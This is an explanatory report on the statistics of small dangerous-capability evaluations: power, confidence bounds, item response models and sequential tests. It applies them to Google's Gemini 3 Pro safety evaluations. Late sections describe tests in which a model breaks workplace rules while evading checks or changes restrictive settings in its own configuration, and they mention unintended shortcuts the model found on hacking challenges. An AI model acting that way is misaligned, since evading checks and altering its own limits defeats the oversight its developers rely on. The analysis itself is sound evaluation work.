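The correlation varies widely between models and tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. On the hardest level, which has 26 questions, GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. At that correlation, its 1,664 runs give about as much information as 41 independent trials.

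One of the formulas that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for confidence intervals treats every run as independent. For GPT-5 on the hardest level it gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. With the design effect included, the figure is 7.8. Later in the same paper they warn that pooling individual runs violates independence, and they split the variance correctly into two parts:

variance of the score = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

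Here n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs per task shrink only the term containing σ_w². If σ_b² is five times σ_w² and there are 400 runs in total, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

### When tasks resemble each other

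The same formula applies to separate tasks that share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems generated by filling in templates with different names and numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points for a hundred problems from a hundred templates, and 9.2 for a hundred problems from ten templates. Problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so the second set was about as informative as 13 independent problems. The correlation was much lower for programming tasks from the same software repository, typically 0.04.

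A developer can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because the results don't vary. The estimate has to come from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same tasks. Qiu tested this approach on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, using results from ten randomly chosen AI systems to predict how much a typical other system's score would fluctuate when the tasks came from fewer repositories. The predictions were accurate to within 3% in most designs, but were less accurate when all the tasks came from a single repository.

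A developer can bootstrap whole sources instead of single problems, but the resulting intervals are unreliable when there are few sources. With ten templates, Qiu's 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With two repositories the figure was 53%, and with one it was zero, since there was nothing to resample. Widening ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, with the correlation taken from earlier data, raised the figure to between 93% and 98%. That correction fails after a perfect score because the normal interval then has zero width. The developer can instead put the equivalent number of trials into the exact formula or Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, and in short tests only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right error rate.

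Even the exact wording of a task can be a source of uncertainty. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small language model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each version, the model answered yes 87.0% of the time without the full stops and 94.8% with them. The difference is overwhelmingly statistically significant, but almost nobody would find it useful. Similarly, thousands of runs of one hacking task with one prompt measure the success rate for that prompt very precisely, but a small rewording could change that rate.

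### Which claim should the threshold concern?

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication by Keller and colleagues, leaves the choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy to the evaluator, who should state it. The choice affects both what the result means and how uncertain it is, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Intervals based on the standard deviation of the questions' results divided by √n are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

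Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three established benchmarks. These statistical models estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each language model. They gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions about the data. Those assumptions would be hard to check with a five-task evaluation, which is far shorter than any of the three benchmarks.

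Most safety thresholds concern what a model could do in the world, so they naturally call for a claim about more than the tested tasks. But a claim about the tested tasks alone can justify an alarm, because a model that reliably completes five realistic attacks is dangerous whether or not it could complete a sixth. A developer can therefore define a threshold over a fixed list of tasks and count every run towards it. This doesn't work for clearing a model, because a hundred failures at five particular attacks are weak evidence that it would fail at others.

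### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail score gives a model that completes nine steps of ten the same zero as one that completes none. Scores between 0 and 1 preserve that difference, but they don't raise the lower bound that a perfect result can justify. A method that guarantees its error rate for every possible pattern of scores must also cover tasks on which the model gets either full marks or nothing. Full marks on seven tasks therefore can't justify a lower bound above 0.65, the bound for seven passes. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) develops a family of guaranteed bounds for such scores and proves that they give the Clopper–Pearson bound when every score is 0 or 1.

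Partial credit seems to help much more with a method that has no such guarantee. Suppose the model scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, an average of 0.86. Student's t-test, which assumes that the average roughly follows a bell curve, gives a lower bound of 0.82 and would trigger even an 80% threshold. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, gives a lower bound of the average minus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), or 0.40 here. The gap is this large because seven similar scores can't rule out that the model would score zero on a substantial share of other tasks. Phan and colleagues' bounds are tighter than Hoeffding's, but any guaranteed method that gave these scores a lower bound above 0.65 would have to rank them ahead of seven full marks.

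Partial credit also changes what the evaluation measures. A model could earn 80% of the marks on every task and never complete one. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on security tasks, treats intermediate checkpoint scores and final success as measures of different things. The checkpoints showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing earlier information largely because it rarely reached the stage where there was any to reuse. Checkpoint scores are useful for diagnosis, but a developer whose threshold concerns completed attacks would need to set a new threshold before using them instead.

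The assumptions behind partial credit can matter more than the data. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* discusses a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who divided self-proliferation tasks into milestones and ran the AI agent ten times from a prepared start at each one. On a task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all 40 runs. Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700, based on a 97.5% Bayesian bound. Forty failures at the whole task would have given an exact upper bound of about 9% at the same confidence level. The reported figure is much lower because they multiplied four small probabilities, which is valid only if there is no other route to the goal and the prepared starts resemble the situations an agent would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* questions both assumptions and cites evidence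 that milestone methods can understate how often agents complete a whole task.

### Item response models

A developer may know from earlier models' results that some tasks are much harder than others. Item response theory, which comes from the scoring of human tests, makes use of this. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes a task is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a, the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time.

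The threshold then becomes a level of ability, and a short test of hard tasks can trigger it. If a model at that level would pass each of four tasks only 30% of the time, and the passes are independent, it would pass all four 0.8% of the time, so four passes would be significant at the 5% level. The extra evidence comes from earlier models' results, which show how hard the tasks are.

When a model passes every task, its best-fitting ability is infinite, because the likelihood of a perfect score keeps rising with ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a bell-curve prior on ability. With such a prior and a standard deviation of 1, seven passes on tasks of average difficulty (with a = 1) give an estimated ability of 1.4. Doubling the standard deviation raises the estimate to 2.4. The same seven passes would therefore trigger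 a threshold set at an ability of 2 under the wider prior but not the narrower one.

*Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three core assumptions of the two-parameter model. Greater ability must never lower the chance of a pass, a single ability must explain the results, and results on different tasks must be independent once that ability is known. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the tasks must fit the model and behave the same way for different groups of test-takers. The last condition may fail for a new frontier model, which could pass a task easily for reasons that don't apply to any of its predecessors.

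Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had unusually plentiful data, with up to 192 language models and about 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks, which measure refusals and truthfulness rather than dangerous skills. A single ability explained 47% of the variance between models, and three explained 77%. The estimates were also unstable. When the team fitted their statistical model to half of the language models and then to the other half, the 25 most discriminating items on AdvBench kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Priors on the item parameters raised this to 68%. A developer with a dozen secret tasks and results from a few earlier models would depend much more on its priors.

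Item response models can also handle partial credit. According to *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a task with five ordered grades can provide up to four times as much information as a pass-or-fail task, provided the grades mark real differences and the graded items are independent given ability. Several grades for the same piece of work are often not independent in this sense.

Ability also differs from success rate. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. A developer who has promised to act at a 50% success rate must therefore decide which ability score corresponds to 50%, and on which tasks, before switching to ability scores.

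## If some result can trigger, when is the evaluation still too weak?

With a fifth hacking task, the developer's rule can trigger, but only on a perfect score. A model that passes 90% of such tasks is far above the 50% threshold, yet it has only a 59% chance of passing all five (0.9⁵). The chance falls to 33% for a model that passes 80% of such tasks and to 17% for one that passes 70%.

These percentages are the test's power at each true rate. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance of triggering is the false-alarm rate, 3.1% here. If no result can trigger, power is zero at every true rate. *Statistical tests to compare motif count exceptionalities*, a paper on how often short DNA patterns occur in two sequences, plots the power of an exact test for several sample sizes and omits the curves for sizes at which no result could be significant.

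When a company tests one model after another, low power causes delay. Suppose it releases three models with true rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, and writes five new tasks for each. There is a 52% chance that none of them triggers the 50% threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this kind of lag mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and let r(u) stand for how sensitive the tests are at severity u. If the threshold is y* and the model has reached level y, the probability that the tests reveal the crossing is

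1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

This probability is zero when the AI model has only just crossed the threshold, and rises as the AI model moves further past it. If r is zero throughout that range, the tests can't reveal the crossing. Bova and colleagues admit that r is hard to estimate, so their theoretical model is more useful for reasoning about delays than for predicting them.

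### The smallest excess a test can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true excess over the threshold that the rule detects with a stated power, usually 80%. With five tasks, solving p⁵ = 0.8 gives a true success rate of p = 0.956, so the model must be about 46 percentage points above the threshold for the rule to detect it 80% of the time.

With eight tasks, seven passes are enough to trigger the threshold. The true pass rate p that gives an 80% chance of triggering it therefore solves p⁸ + 8p⁷(1 − p) = 0.8, so p is about 0.90. With twenty tasks, fifteen passes are enough, and p is 0.80. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of tasks, using an exact one-sided 5% test, a 50% threshold and independent tasks.

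| Tasks | Passes needed | False-alarm rate at 50% | Power at 70% | Power at 90% | True rate caught 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 59% | 96% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% | 12% | 53% | 96% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.8% | 8% | 48% | 97% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 26% | 81% | 90% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 31% | 91% | 86% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 25% | 89% | 87% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 53% | 99% | 78% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% | 99% | 80% |
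| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 73% | over 99.9% | 72% |

If a policy sets its threshold at 50% and a company tests with five tasks, a model needs a true success rate of about 96% to trigger the threshold 80% of the time. With a 90% threshold and 29 tasks, the fewest that make a trigger possible, the model needs a true rate of 99.2%. A model with a true rate of 95% would trigger that threshold 23% of the time.

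Small uplift trials have the same weakness. With four people in each group, Fisher's exact test is significant only if everyone with the model succeeds and everyone without it fails. Even if the model raised the success rate from 10% to 90%, that result would occur only 43% of the time.

The 80% figure for power is a convention. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, argues that no meaningful line separates adequate from inadequate power, because of how a study's value depends on its size. A five-task evaluation that catches a model with a 90% success rate 59% of the time is better than none. But even 80% power may be too low, because a rule with that power and a 5% false-alarm rate misses a dangerous model four times as often as it raises an alarm over one exactly at the threshold. A company that considers a missed danger worse than an unnecessary safeguard would want those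 two error rates reversed.

### Why one more task can make the test worse

For a model with a true rate of 90%, power is 59% with five tasks, 53% with six, 48% with seven and 81% with eight. Adding two tasks to the original five therefore makes the model less likely to trigger the threshold.

This is because the 5% limit allows no failures until there are eight tasks. Each task added before then gives a capable model another chance to fail. At eight tasks, the limit allows a failure, so the power jumps. These slow falls and sudden jumps repeat as more tasks are added, giving the graph of power against the number of tasks a sawtooth shape.

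Even in much larger samples, adding a few observations can lower the power. Documentation from the software company SAS gives the example of an airline that wants to show that a new schedule has cut late arrivals from 30% to 20%. The power is 80.4% with 119 flights, falls to 76.2% with 122, rises to 81.2% with 123, and stays above 80% only from 130 onwards. The jumps come at the same sample sizes whatever the true rate, because they depend only on how many late flights the test allows. A planner can therefore find the best sample sizes to choose from without knowing how the new schedule performs.

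For a 50% threshold, the good sizes are 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 18, 21 and 23 tasks. Eighteen tasks are better than 20, because the chance of catching a model with a true success rate of 80% is 87% with 18 tasks and 80% with 20.

A developer with twenty good tasks should still use all of them rather than drop two. The extra tasks add information, but the strict 5% limit prevents the rule from using it. With seven tasks, a rule that triggers on six passes has a false-alarm rate of 6.25% and catches the 90% model 85% of the time, compared with 48% for the rule that stays below 5%. Most developers would accept the higher false-alarm rate if they saw both rules' numbers.

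The sawtooth can also make comparisons between statistical methods misleading on short tests. One method may seem more powerful only because its actual false-alarm rate is closer to 5%. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* compares several tests of randomness and finds that, for sequences of eight items, the attainable false-alarm rates closest to 5% are 0.37% and 10.47%. The paper therefore does not rank the tests by power at that length.

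### Planning formulas

Most guides to planning an evaluation use a formula based on the bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper, gives one for comparing two models on the same n questions. The minimum detectable difference is

δ = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n].

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' average scores. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between repeated answers to the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the first bracket is about 2.8.

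In Miller's worked example there are 198 questions, ω² is 1/9 and both σ² terms are 1/6. With one answer per question, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 percentage points. With ten answers per question it falls to 7.5 points. Further repeats would help little, since they can't reduce ω². To detect a difference of three points with no variation between answers, Miller calculates that an evaluation needs 969 questions, and suggests that new ones should have at least 1,000. (The 1/9 seems to be a slip. Miller derives it from two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, which gives 1/12, and 727 questions would then be enough.)

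The formula is a good starting point for long evaluations, but it fails for very short ones. For one model, five pass-or-fail tasks and a 50% threshold, the one-sided version gives a success rate of 0.5 + 2.49 × √(0.25/5), or 106%, which is impossible. The exact answer is 96%.

Less obvious errors occur at moderate sample sizes. A'Hern (2001) criticises a standard approximate method for planning small cancer trials. For distinguishing a 20% response rate from 5% with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test, the method gives a sample size of 34 patients. But an exact test with 34 patients requires at least five responses for a significant result, and a treatment with a 20% response rate has only an 84% chance of producing them. The trial would therefore miss about one in six such treatments, rather than the planned one in ten.

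When one group in a comparison has a fixed size, enlarging the other improves precision only up to a limit, so some targets remain out of reach. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), which concerns tests of whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, compares suspect questions with a fixed set of 250 clean ones. Adding suspect questions can never make the comparison as precise as 250 independent observations, because the clean set's own uncertainty remains. The same kind of limit affects an uplift trial that reuses an old control group. With ten controls and unlimited new participants, the comparison is roughly as precise as one between two groups of twenty.

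According to the same paper, researchers who evaluate language models usually inherit a benchmark's length instead of choosing a sample size to reach a target power. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) is an exception, with a section titled "What could the experiment have detected?" *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) is another. It reports minimum detectable effects at 80% power for tests with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. The smallest biases it found were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, in experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections for multiple tests.

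*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan to study how models perform in different languages, is stricter. Its researchers will simulate the whole analysis and choose the smallest number of items for which they can be 95% confident that the power is at least 90%. A trial calculation with invented data gave 2,352 items, but the researchers will set the actual numbers after a pilot.

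Those projects look for differences of a few percentage points, while a dangerous capability evaluation may only need to distinguish a model that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, which takes about eight tasks. Distinguishing low rates takes far more samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and telling those apart takes about 3,700 prompts per model for 80% power with a one-sided 5% test.

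### Why the observed score is no guide to power

A developer whose evaluation didn't trigger may want to know afterwards whether the test was strong enough. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, argue that it is fundamentally flawed to interpret results using power calculated after the experiment, for example by taking the observed score as the true rate. They found recommendations for such calculations in 19 applied journals.

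Their first objection is that this "observed power" adds no information, because the p-value already determines it. For example, an evaluation with twelve tasks and a 50% threshold triggers at ten passes. If the model passes six, its observed rate is 50%, which gives an observed power of 1.9%. If it passes nine, its observed rate is 75%, which gives an observed power of 39%.

People who use observed power also wrongly conclude that a negative result is more reassuring when the power was high. By that logic, nine passes would be better evidence of safety than six, although nine is one pass short of an alarm. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

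A more careful developer might fix the dangerous rate in advance at 90%, for which the twelve-task evaluation has 89% power. That figure describes the design correctly, but the developer can't conclude from it that every model that fails to trigger has a true rate below 90%. A model with a true rate of 90% passes nine or fewer tasks 11% of the time, so a score of nine doesn't rule out that rate at the 5% level. A score of six does, because a 90% model would score that low only about once in 2,000 evaluations. The power is 89% in both cases, so the developer needs the score to tell whether a 90% rate is ruled out.

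Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals, which show the true rates that the data rule out, or a test that reverses the burden of proof. A developer can apply the second option by using the clearance region.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that people have taken the criticism of post-hoc power too far, and that a power analysis isn't invalid just because someone does it after the data are in. That is fair when the assumed success rate doesn't come from the result itself. An outside reader can calculate that a published five-task evaluation would have missed a model with a 90% success rate 41% of the time, and the developer could have calculated the same figure a year earlier. This is a valid criticism of the design, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

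### When further testing is futile

Partway through an evaluation, a developer can combine the results so far with the model's chances of passing the remaining tasks. Medical statisticians do this to decide whether a trial is futile, meaning it has little or no chance of reaching its goal.

Certain futility is the easiest case. With twelve tasks and ten passes needed, the third failure settles the matter, since at most nine passes remain possible. Stopping there is called curtailment. It doesn't reduce power, because the verdict could no longer change. A model with a true rate of 50% would reach its third failure after about six tasks on average, so the developer would save about half the work. (The developer should still finish if it also wants a good estimate of the success rate, because stopping at a failure biases the observed score downwards.)

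Stochastic curtailment also stops a trial when success is merely unlikely. *A stochastically curtailed two-arm randomised phase II trial design for binary outcomes* (Law, Grayling and Mander, 2020) presents a version for trials that compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. To use stochastic curtailment in an evaluation, the developer calculates the conditional power, the probability that the evaluation will trigger by the end given the results so far.

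Suppose the model has passed four of the first six tasks and must pass all six that remain to reach the threshold. The probability that it will is 53% (0.9⁶) if its true pass rate is 90%, but only 9% if its true rate equals the observed 67%. A developer who stops whenever this probability, called conditional power, falls below 20% would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second.

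A trial's conditional power is its chance of ending with a positive result, given the data so far. In *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025) advise calculating it mainly from the effect the trial was designed to detect, because early trends are unreliable. They calculate that a trial with 90% power would have 69% if it calculated conditional power from the current trend at six checks and stopped whenever the result was 20% or less. If it used the effect it was designed to detect, it would keep at least 87.5% power even with continuous checking.

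Their main example is LUME-Lung 2, a trial of a lung cancer drug. At the halfway analysis, conditional power was 10% under the current trend and would have been 62% under the original assumption. Because 10% was below the trial's limit of 20%, the monitoring board recommended stopping enrolment. More than a year later, the final analysis showed a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). The interim analysis also assessed disease progression differently from the final one, so the trend may not be the only reason for the reversal.

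Developers have even more reason than drug companies to be careful about stopping early, since they could miss a dangerous model. They should at least state what they assumed about future data. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of trials claimed futility without giving any statistical details. Eleven trials reported a value for conditional power, and only two of those stated this assumption.

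Predictive power averages the chance of triggering over all possible true rates, weighted by how plausible each is after the results so far, so it doesn't require choosing between the two assumptions. With a uniform prior and four passes in six, it is 12%. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* explains that this mixes a Bayesian average with an ordinary significance test at the end. If the final rule is Bayesian too, the result is called a "predictive probability". In this example, a rule that triggers when there is at least a 95% probability that the true rate exceeds 50% needs nine passes instead of ten, which raises the chance of triggering to 34%.

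A developer can also decide in advance to check the results once, partway through. *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints* studies trials that compare one treatment with a fixed response rate, which have the same structure as a set of tasks with a threshold. These trials stop after the first stage if too few patients respond. In the twelve-task evaluation, stopping after six tasks if the model has passed three or fewer doesn't reduce the chance of triggering the threshold, and it ends the test early for 66% of models with a true pass rate of 50%. Stopping at four or fewer passes ends it early for 89% of these models, but lowers the chance of catching a model with a true pass rate of 90% from 89% to 84%.

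Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also ask whether a negative result would still be meaningful. In ACTIV-4B, a trial of blood-thinning treatments for COVID-19 outpatients, the researchers expected 4% to 8% of the control group to become seriously ill or die. After 558 patients had started treatment, only five across all four groups had done so. The trial stopped because it could no longer show whether the treatments worked. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues similarly had too few successes. Organisers of such a trial can recalculate its power partway through from the total number of successes, without looking at which group did better.

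An empty trigger region is futility before the first run. Conditional power is already zero at the start, whatever the model's true rate.

### Sequential tests and e-values

A developer might instead check the results after every task and raise the alarm as soon as they are convincing. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for this kind of repeated checking. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the developer runs an exact 5% test after each of twenty tasks and stops at the first significant result. A model exactly at the threshold would then cause a false alarm about 10% of the time. With no limit on the number of tasks, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

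Sequential tests correct for repeated checking. A common kind uses e-values, which resemble winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. The developer starts with one unit of money and bets on each task at odds that would be fair if the model's true rate were 50%. If the null hypothesis is true, the developer can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever turning one unit into twenty is at most 1 in 20. The evaluation therefore triggers when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer labelled examples, relies on the same guarantee.

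One way to place the bets is to use a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of each result at a dangerous rate by its probability at the threshold. If the dangerous rate is 90% and the threshold is 50%, each pass multiplies the total by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Five straight passes bring the total to 18.9 and six bring it to 34, so the model needs six in a row.

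| Failures so far | Passes that trigger, number of tasks fixed in advance | Passes that trigger, likelihood ratio checked after every task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |

Checking after every task requires slightly stronger evidence to trigger the threshold. With at most twelve tasks, the likelihood ratio detects a 90% model 79% of the time, compared with 89% for a single test at the end. But more than half of such models trigger the threshold after only six tasks.

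E-values have the same attainability limit as an exact test. A perfect score on n tasks has probability p₀ⁿ at the threshold, so a fair bet starting with 1 can return at most 1/p₀ⁿ. The total can therefore reach 1/α only if p₀ⁿ is at most α. With four tasks and a 50% threshold, the largest possible total is 16, below the 20 needed at α = 5%. With a 90% threshold, a developer needs at least 29 tasks. Staking everything on every task can trigger with that many, but a single failure reduces the total to zero. Betting by the likelihood ratio of 95% to 90% is less risky but needs 56 straight passes.

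Other stopping rules aim for precision instead of a verdict. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, presents software that keeps testing until a Bayesian interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trial settings with about 200 items each, it avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned runs while changing the average score very little. When estimated performance falls below 1%, the software by default treats the interval as five times wider, so that testing runs longer and is more likely to include a rare success. This approach suits long evaluations, but a dozen tasks can't produce such narrow intervals. With a uniform prior, even if a model fails every attempt, it takes 81 attempts for a 97% interval to become less than five percentage points wide.

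### Audits that choose tasks as they go

Human testers often choose the next task based on what a model has just done. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-values to such audits, which typically have only 10 to 50 cases. The aim is to find kinds of input on which an AI system performs below a required level. A developer could instead use the method to look for kinds of task on which a model is dangerously good.

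The audit tests two null hypotheses at once. The "model's null" is that the system has no weakness of this kind in any sufficiently large group of inputs. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find such a weakness within a fixed number of observations, m. Rejecting the first shows that the system has a weakness, and rejecting the second means that it has passed this audit.

In an experiment with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave simulated systems a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where to look could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who chose questions by a fixed plan had much less power and often passed systems that had the weakness. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for proof that the system is robust.

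A pass can take many more tasks to establish than a weakness. A second experiment required 83% accuracy on extracting social information from clinical notes. A single wrong answer could multiply the evidence of a weakness by up to 1/0.17, or 5.9, so two in a row could in principle be enough to reach the threshold of 20. A correct answer could multiply the evidence for a pass by at most 1/0.83, or 1.2, so reaching 20 would take at least 17 correct answers.

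Those 17 answers can't come early, either. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the m-th observation, the chance that a method of this kind correctly passes a system can't exceed its permitted chance of wrongly passing one. The auditor might still find the weakness with the next question. If the budget is 30 observations and the money runs out after 20, the audit can reveal a weakness but has no useful power to pass the system.

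Adaptive audits also can't test a threshold for a model's average success rate, because the auditor deliberately chooses unusual tasks. A developer who wants to use an adaptive audit must define the threshold for the worst group of tasks and say how large a group has to be to count.

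## Do published evaluations and safety frameworks contain rules that cannot fire?

The published rules are mostly looser than the one in the four-task example. Google and Anthropic compare a raw score with a threshold, or have experts interpret the results. None of the rules described below includes a significance test or a confidence level, so none has exactly the fault of the four-task evaluation. But some of the test suites are so short that requiring 95% confidence would make some thresholds impossible to trigger, and for others the developer hasn't stated which score would count as a trigger.

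Neither company made the confidence calculations below, which use the exact one-sided test at the 5% level and treat the tasks as independent samples from a wider class. Real suites contain hand-picked and often related tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### Google's cyber challenges

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of hacking challenges. The older set includes 12 hard challenges that each test a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and Google judged that the new model had met the alert threshold. The newer set has 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which the model may have to exploit one weakness, explore the network behind it and then exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to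 finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level, at which it would help attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

So the alert rule did fire. Google could instead have promised to act only if it was 95% confident that the model's true success rate was above a stated threshold. After 11 passes out of 12, the 95% lower bound on that rate is 66%, so the result would have triggered a 65% threshold. A 70% threshold would have required all 12 passes, and no score could have triggered an 80% threshold.

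Two of the 11 passes were doubtful because the model had found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts and decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges in the intended way, so they counted both as passes to be cautious. Without them, the score would have been 9 out of 12, which would not have triggered the 50% threshold because its p-value is 7.3%. With only 12 challenges, a judgement about two transcripts can matter as much as the choice of statistical test.

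The alert threshold is hard to work out. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, although the Gemini 2.5 models solved only half of these 12 challenges. If the threshold hasn't changed, solving six or fewer must be enough to reach it. But Google may have based the earlier alert on other tests, some of which it has since retired, in which case the current threshold could be anywhere up to 11.

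Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has a 53% chance of solving a challenge, and one that succeeds in 4% has a 95% chance. This makes the evaluation sensitive, which is reasonable when a real attacker can also keep trying. But the model with a 1% success rate would have only a 10% chance with 10 attempts and an 87% chance with 200, and Google has used both attempt limits for other models. A threshold of, say, eight solved challenges is therefore easier to reach when testers allow more attempts.

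The rise from 6 to 11 is just large enough that it could be significant. If Gemini 3 Pro solved everything the older models had solved, all five differences favour it, and the one-sided p-value is 3.1%. If the challenge it failed was one they had solved, six differences favour it and one goes against it, and the p-value is 6.25%. Google also gave the newer model better tools and more steps, and warns that the results aren't strictly comparable.

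The 13 newer challenges matter more, because they supported the decision that the model was below the critical level. With no passes in 13, the upper bound on the true success rate is 21%. That is low enough to clear a model at a 25% threshold but slightly too high for a 20% threshold, which would take 14 tasks with no passes. Google hasn't said what success rate on these challenges would correspond to the critical level, so outsiders can't tell whether 21% is low enough.

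If Google gave each of the 13 challenges 75 attempts as well, the model failed all 975 attempts. That would put its average success rate on those challenges below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence about those challenges but much weaker evidence about other attacks. The set covers seven patterns of attack, so if each challenge belongs to one pattern, at least one pattern has only a single challenge. Failing that one challenge is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% on other challenges of that pattern.

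A more serious problem is that the scoring gives no credit for completing part of an attack. The critical level concerns how much a model helps attackers, who could finish a partly completed attack themselves, and Google considers partial automation of the key skills a way to make attacks cheaper. A score of 0 out of 13 can show that the model doesn't replace the attacker, but 11 out of 12 on the separate bottlenecks suggests that it could save the attacker a good deal of work. Google's experts had to weigh these two results without a published rule for doing so. Google kept safeguards against cyber misuse in place after the alert.

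### Five research tasks and four stealth tasks

Google uses RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours, to test whether a model can automate AI research. It leaves out two that need internet access. The remaining five have graded scores. If they were pass-or-fail tasks, a model would have to pass all five to trigger a 50% threshold with confidence. Google reports an overall score "substantially below" the alert threshold but doesn't give the threshold in its written account.

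For four of the five tasks, the top of Google's 95% interval is always the best score from its 24 runs of that task. To imitate an engineer's 32-hour budget, Google repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 runs at random and, for these four tasks, kept the best score in each draw. About half of the draws include the best run, so its score is always the top of the interval. If the 24 runs were unlucky, the interval would be too low, however many times Google repeated the draws. This matters because a developer needs the top of the interval to show that a model is below a threshold. The interval also reflects only differences between runs, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from having just five tasks.

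The smallest suite concerns misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. Google tests for stealth, such as breaking workplace rules while evading occasional checks, and for situational awareness, such as noticing and changing a restrictive setting in the model's own configuration. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges. Google set no explicit criterion for acceptable risk for these results because it considers the research too new, but it still concluded that the model was below the critical levels.

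Suppose Google had set a 50% threshold for each suite and required confidence before acting. As in the four-task example, no score on the four stealth tasks could have triggered the threshold or cleared the model. (Elsewhere in the same report, Google gives the number of stealth evaluations as five, in which case a perfect score would have triggered it.) On the awareness suite, nine or more passes would have triggered the threshold, and two or fewer would have cleared the model. The model passed three, which gives a p-value of 11.3% for clearance, so the verdict would have been "cannot rule out".

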